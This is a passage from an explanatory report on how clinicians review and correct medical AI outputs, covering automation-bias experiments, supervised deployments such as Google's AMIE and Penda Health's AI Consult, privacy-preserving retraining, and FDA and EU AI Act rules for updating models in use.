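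The fourth experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, is older and involved no real AI. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Task | What happened when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|
| Replying to patients | Physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts on average |
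| Answering dermatology questions | Physicians gave up 17 of 48 right answers (35%) |
| Diagnosing lung samples | 12 of 120 wrong predictions led to harm under the trial's strict definition (10%) |
| Rating mammograms, very experienced readers | Correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% |
| Rating mammograms, inexperienced readers | Correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% |

The lung trial's 12 harmful cases were only 0.2% of its 5,264 readings, partly because the AI's prediction was wrong in just 120 readings. A hospital with a less accurate model, or with unusual patients, could see many more harmful cases.

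In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 readings (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. Right advice led them to correct a mistake in only 29. The 7%, the paper's headline figure, understates the risk when the AI was wrong, because the 560 readings include those where it was right. Time pressure didn't make reversals of correct judgements more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

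The experiments differ too much to rank strictly, but the physicians who replied to patients did especially badly. According to Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*, all but one of them sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 90% of the group called the drafts trustworthy. One likely reason they did worse is that the pathologists and dermatologists had to reach a diagnosis themselves, while a doctor who opens a finished reply may never work out what they would have written.

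Fluent text may well make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. The mammogram figures can't be applied directly to ordinary practice, because the experimenters first built the readers' trust and then made 30% of the suggestions wrong.

Explaining the AI's advice doesn't reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also describes randomised trials in which physicians who used AI did no better than the AI alone, as in the dermatology experiment.

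Some evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The researchers consider this compelling evidence against direct copying. But the notes would also look alike if doctors paid little attention to the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong assessment.

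### No safety stops in Google's clinic study

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stricter kind of review, in which a physician watched every patient's chat with Google's chatbot AMIE live through screen sharing and could interrupt it. AMIE interviewed patients at a Boston primary care practice up to five days before an urgent appointment, asking about their symptoms and suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor.

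The physicians were trained to step in if someone was at immediate risk of harm, the chatbot caused serious distress, the conversation could cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointment. No physician stopped a chat. By the $3/n$ rule, 98 cases without a stop are still compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%.

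That figure counts only problems serious enough to stop a chat. Supervisors spoke up three times. They asked one patient about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, clarified for another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the later journal version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

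The team also switched models halfway through the study, after 50 chats, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. If the two models behave differently, each has only about 50 clean cases, which can't rule out a problem rate of about 6%. Brodeur and colleagues expected the switch to reduce performance only minimally. They may be right, but 50 chats are too few to confirm it.

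The patients were also lower-risk than average. Clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care, and the study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies. A clean record with them is weak evidence of how AMIE would handle the man with chest pain.

The results support a larger trial. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and evaluators who didn't know the source of each management plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and those of the clinic's clinicians. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to Google's announcement (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

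The second layer of review was weaker than the first. The patient's own clinician received a transcript before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to read it. They returned no survey for the other 38 visits, so a safety plan that relied on clinicians reading the transcript would have failed in at least 16 of the 98 visits. The live supervisor made that less dangerous, but having a physician watch every chat uses up much of the time that a chatbot might save.

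### Reducing supervision in stages

A pilot in Utah is designed to reduce physician review in stages. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

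Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong at any stage. If they notice only a share $d$ of the errors in front of them, the $3/n$ bound on the error rate rises to $3/(nd)$:

| Clean cases | Reviewers notice every error | Reviewers notice one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The catch rate in the last column comes from the experiment on patient messages. Checking a prescription against a short list is probably easier, so Utah's reviewers may catch a larger share of errors. The people running the pilot could measure this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue, with a safeguard to stop them reaching patients, and counting how many the physicians catch.

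Whether 3% is good enough depends on the drug. Most mistakes with an acne cream cause irritation or delay, so starting with a short list of creams is sensible, but the same uncertainty would be unacceptable for warfarin.

The last stage detects common problems better than rare ones. If the AI makes a serious error in one case in 200 and the physician checks 20 cases a week, the chance of seeing an error in any given week is about 10%, and finding the first one would take about ten weeks on average. Checking high-risk cases as well as a random sample would help. A clean record applies only to the version of the AI that was checked, so a substantial update should bring back some of the earlier supervision.

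### Penda Health: an AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, clinicians write the notes and treatment plans and a tool called AI Consult checks them for mistakes, which reverses the usual roles. A green mark means no concern, yellow means optional advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship rather than a medical degree.

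Before introducing the current version of the tool, Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version. It could rate 99 of the outputs and found none unsafe. But an audit this small can miss unsafe outputs, as a later trial illustrates. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), independent physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and rated 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 plainly so. If 1.1% of outputs were plainly unsafe, an audit of 99 would find none of them about a third of the time. The comparison is rough, because the tool had changed and outputs with red alerts aren't typical.

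The trial also shows that a dismissed alert is a poor training label, because training the model to avoid whatever clinicians ignored would suppress a lot of good advice. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. Reviewers had rated 918 of the outputs mostly or definitely safe. Even if clinicians ignored all 82 of the others, at least 150 of the 232 ignored outputs were rated mostly or definitely safe. The reviewers considered the clinician's response to the alert unjustified in 71.6% of cases overall.

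The benefit to patients remains uncertain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had the tool, AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues then randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with a small increase.

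The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The expert reviewers did find that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans. During the earlier study, Penda had also coached clinicians to act on alerts, whereas the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

### Where the corrections go

Published accounts of these deployments describe changes to instructions and software, not retraining on clinicians' corrections. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that Penda did not fine-tune. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that the model was not specifically trained on Kenyan patient data before deployment. Google's AMIE also used general Gemini models without medical fine-tuning. The team adjusted AMIE's prompts before the study, using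 clinicians' feedback and simulated patients. In New York, better prompts raised the use of drafts from 12% to 20%.

Yao and colleagues' work at Abridge is the closest example of training on routine corrections, but it doesn't show whether a product used in clinics became safer. Public evidence is scarce, though companies may well retrain their systems on corrections without publishing the results. Hospitals should therefore ask suppliers what they do with doctors' edits and whether anyone has measured the effect on errors.

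An advantage of changing the instructions is that people interpret the feedback first. During testing at Penda, AI Consult produced too many red alerts about missing details in patients' histories. The alerts were reasonable, but recording every detail they requested would have changed the clinics' record-keeping too drastically, so the team relaxed the threshold for them. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, because clinicians need these signs to choose tests and make a diagnosis. After later feedback, the team stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't perform. Training the model automatically on dismissed alerts could have weakened the useful warnings along with the impractical ones.

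Penda also had to change how its clinicians used the tool. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display.

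Clinicians with AI Consult also began to make fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. Over the study, the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed at 45–50%. The model's parameters hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the clinicians, who had apparently learned from its feedback.

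## What limits apply to reusing patient data and updating a model in use?

Feedback from a clinic contains patients' records, and a model trained on it can sometimes reveal information from them. Retraining also changes a system that a regulator or hospital has already assessed as safe, so the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

### OpenAI's change of policy

In July 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. OpenAI promised in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) not to train its foundation models on the connected data or on conversations that used it, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose". It had made a similar promise about an earlier version in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*.

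OpenAI kept only half of that promise in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November. It still doesn't train its foundation models on the synced records, but it may now use conversations that draw on those records to improve its models, unless the user has turned model improvement off. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports that this setting is on by default for personal accounts and covers all of a user's chats. OpenAI excludes business and healthcare workspaces by default.

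A conversation about a medical record can repeat the record's most sensitive parts. Suppose the woman who takes warfarin connects her record to ChatGPT and asks about ibuprofen. ChatGPT might reply that her dose is 5 mg and that her last blood test showed unusually slow clotting. OpenAI wouldn't train on the record, but it could train on that reply. If she disconnects the account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but the details in her chats remain until she deletes the chats too. Deleting a chat can't undo training that has already happened.

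These conversations could be valuable for safety. A reviewer who sees the relevant part of the record can notice that a reply ignored the warfarin, even if the patient never mentioned it. The problem is consent, because someone who connected a record in August relied on a promise that lasted less than four months, and a setting they may never have opened now counts as permission. The notice doesn't specify whether OpenAI may use conversations from before the change. Asking users a separate question when they connect their records would probably yield less data but much clearer permission.

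Hospitals generally have less freedom to reuse data than consumer chatbot companies do. US health privacy law applies to hospitals and to the suppliers that handle records for them, so a supplier usually needs patients' authorisation, or has to remove identifying details, before it can use doctors' edits to develop its own products. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare disease and an unusual job can together identify a person in a small town.

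### Limiting what one record can reveal

PrivMedChat, the chatbot project that used physicians' real replies as preferred answers, addresses this risk with differential privacy. Software had already removed identifying details, but Bhujel still treated the consultations as sensitive because rare combinations of symptoms might identify someone.

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. For any set $S$ of possible trained models,

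$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. PrivMedChat sets $\delta$, a small allowance for exceptions, at 1 in 100,000. Ignoring $\delta$, adding one record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely with a budget of 1, and at most about 1,100 times as likely with a budget of 7.

Private data enter PrivMedChat at every stage of training.

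| Stage | Private material | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Patients' questions and physicians' replies | 174,957 |
| Reward model | Preference pairs built from those replies | 27,410 |
| Reinforcement learning | Patients' questions, used as prompts | 25,968 |

Bhujel protects each stage in the same way. For every example $i$ in a batch $B$, the software calculates a gradient $g_i$, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that the example calls for. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total:

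$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{|B|}\left(\sum_{i\in B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\;\|g_i\|/C)} + \text{noise}\right).$$

PrivMedChat sets $C$, the limit on gradient length, to 1. A record whose gradient has a length of 8 therefore affects the update no more than one with a length of 1, and the added noise makes it hard to tell whether either record was in the training data.

Differential privacy makes it harder for a model to learn from corrections of rare errors, because it is meant to limit how much the model learns from any one record. A doctor's correction of an unusual drug interaction may produce a large gradient because the model gave it a low probability, but clipping then shrinks that gradient, so the correction has little effect. Developers could ask clinicians to invent cases that teach the same lesson, since invented cases don't need this protection.

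The privacy budgets in PrivMedChat may also be larger than they appear. Bhujel reports totals from 1 to 7 and says the budgets of the three stages add up. But the detailed accounts give each stage the full amount, so three stages at 7 would total 21. A more precise calculation could lower this, though not below 7. The guarantee covers a single training example rather than a whole patient. Someone with ten consultations in the data could need roughly ten times the budget, and Bhujel acknowledges that protecting whole patients would take more noise or less training.

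### The cost in quality

Bhujel describes the loss of quality as modest, but accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "maybe", suggests otherwise.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 55.4% | 0.6% |
| RLHF without privacy | 63.6% | 52.0% |
| PrivMedChat, all four budgets | 53.6–55.2% | 4.6–12.7% |

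The private models answered "yes" to most questions, much like the untrained one, and lost the entire gain in accuracy. Raising the privacy budget from 1 to 7 didn't restore it. Bhujel's view is more favourable partly because PrivMedChat's answers matched physicians' wording about as closely as those from RLHF without privacy, but similar wording is a poor guide to safety.

Three AI judges also gave PrivMedChat a higher overall score than a model with non-private supervised fine-tuning, 2.86 against 2.40. They didn't score the non-private RLHF model, so this comparison can't show how much privacy protection lowered the score or how much RLHF raised it.

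The practical gain in privacy was too small to measure. Bhujel tried six attacks that guess whether a particular record was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 means random guessing, they scored 0.51 to 0.56 against PrivMedChat and 0.52 to 0.55 against RLHF without privacy. No model revealed any of the 25 test strings planted in the training data. Bhujel attributes the attacks' poor performance against the non-private models to limited training. The formal guarantee still has some value because it also covers attacks not yet invented, but a hospital would have to accept a less accurate model to get it.

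### The US plan for changes made in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for some future updates when they first submit a product. They do this by including a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should have three parts.

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on new clinicians' corrections to reduce missed drug interactions.
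- **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the results an update must achieve.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission. A change outside the plan needs new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use. Retraining a drafting tool on more drug interactions might fit the plan, but letting it send replies without a doctor would not. If an update misses its target, the maker can't lower the target afterwards and still rely on the plan.

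The approach suits changes with a clear and measurable purpose. It is harder to apply to a general language model, because training it to warn about ibuprofen might also alter its advice on chest pain, so the protocol needs to test abilities that the update was not meant to change. The plan is available only for software that counts as a medical device. US law excludes some tools that advise clinicians if they can independently review the reasons for the advice, and many tools that only draft notes may also fall outside the definition.

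### Oversight and feedback loops in the EU

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act cover output review and retraining, but neither article applies yet. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The article doesn't require anyone to train the model on overseers' corrections.

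Article 15, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must prevent biased outputs from affecting what these systems learn later, or make this as unlikely as they can. For example, a model might omit pain treatment from its draft notes more often for one group of patients. If busy doctors sign those drafts and the developer trains on them, the next version will learn the omission as correct practice.

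The scope of Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act is less clear for a model that stays fixed in use and is retrained every six months. A developer could argue that such a model doesn't "continue to learn", although the same bias can pass from one version to the next. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the article more generally.

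To look for this kind of bias, developers may need sensitive data about patients. Article 4a, added by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), exceptionally allows them to use such data when synthetic or anonymised data won't do. Developers have to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them after correcting the bias. This permission doesn't extend to general training on patients' records.

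A medical system can count as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a system qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment. According to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI*, those laws include the rules on medical devices. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Annex III separately lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. A general chatbot can fall outside both groups even if many people ask it about their health, because the classification depends largely on the purpose its provider gives it.

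The July 2026 regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It postponed the hospital's own oversight duties under Article 26 along with them. The rules were delayed partly because of a shortage of technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

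The rules for medical devices could still become lighter. By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 15, can be limited. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025).

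Like the FDA, the EU treats planned and unplanned changes differently. The marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

The transition rules may discourage useful updates. A type of system on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. In 2029, a maker could therefore have a reason to leave a known error uncorrected if retraining the model would count as a significant change and trigger a full assessment.

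### One update from correction to release

Suppose a company sells a tool that drafts replies to patients, and doctors have corrected 5,000 of its drafts. The company first removes every correction it lacks permission to use. Clinicians then separate safety corrections from style changes, and a second clinician checks each safety correction. Before training, the company writes down the results the new version must achieve. It also puts all of each patient's messages in either the training data or the test data, so the model can't score well by memorizing details about a patient.

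The company then runs the old and new versions on the same 2,000 test cases, none of which it has used for training. The numbers here are invented.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 1,945 | 15 |
| **Old version wrong** | 25 | 15 |

The new version makes 30 errors instead of 40, having fixed 25 and introduced 15 new ones. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two versions were equally good. Doctors also need to read the 15 new errors. If 14 are vague sentences and one doubles a dose of warfarin, the company shouldn't release the update, even though it makes fewer errors overall.

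A fixed test set lets developers compare versions, but it becomes less reliable with use. Each time they choose the trial version with the best score, they fit their choice a little more closely to those 2,000 cases. A second set that they don't use until the final decision reduces this problem. When guidelines change, clinicians have to correct the reference answers, and the company has to retest the old version on the corrected set.

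Next, the new version can draft replies in the background while doctors see only the old version's drafts. Reviewers read the cases where the two give different advice, which takes far less time than reading everything. The new version can't harm patients at this stage, but this stage also can't show how doctors will respond to its drafts.

The company then releases the update for 5% of messages, or 1,000 a month. If the new version makes a serious error in one draft out of 500, there is about a 14% chance that it makes none in the first month. If doctors notice only a third of the errors, as in the experiment on patient messages, there is about a 51% chance that they notice none that month. A month with no reported errors is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe, and a second clinician should independently check the riskiest messages before the company expands the release.

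The company also needs to be able to return to the previous model, which Article 15 encourages by mentioning backup and fail-safe plans. It should keep the old model with its instructions and software, and practise switching to it. Switching back stops the new version's errors but doesn't recall advice that patients have already received, so the clinic needs a record of which version drafted each message. Switching back also restores the old version's mistakes. If the update had taught the tool to warn about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the clinic would need another safeguard for patients at risk from that combination until a corrected version was ready.
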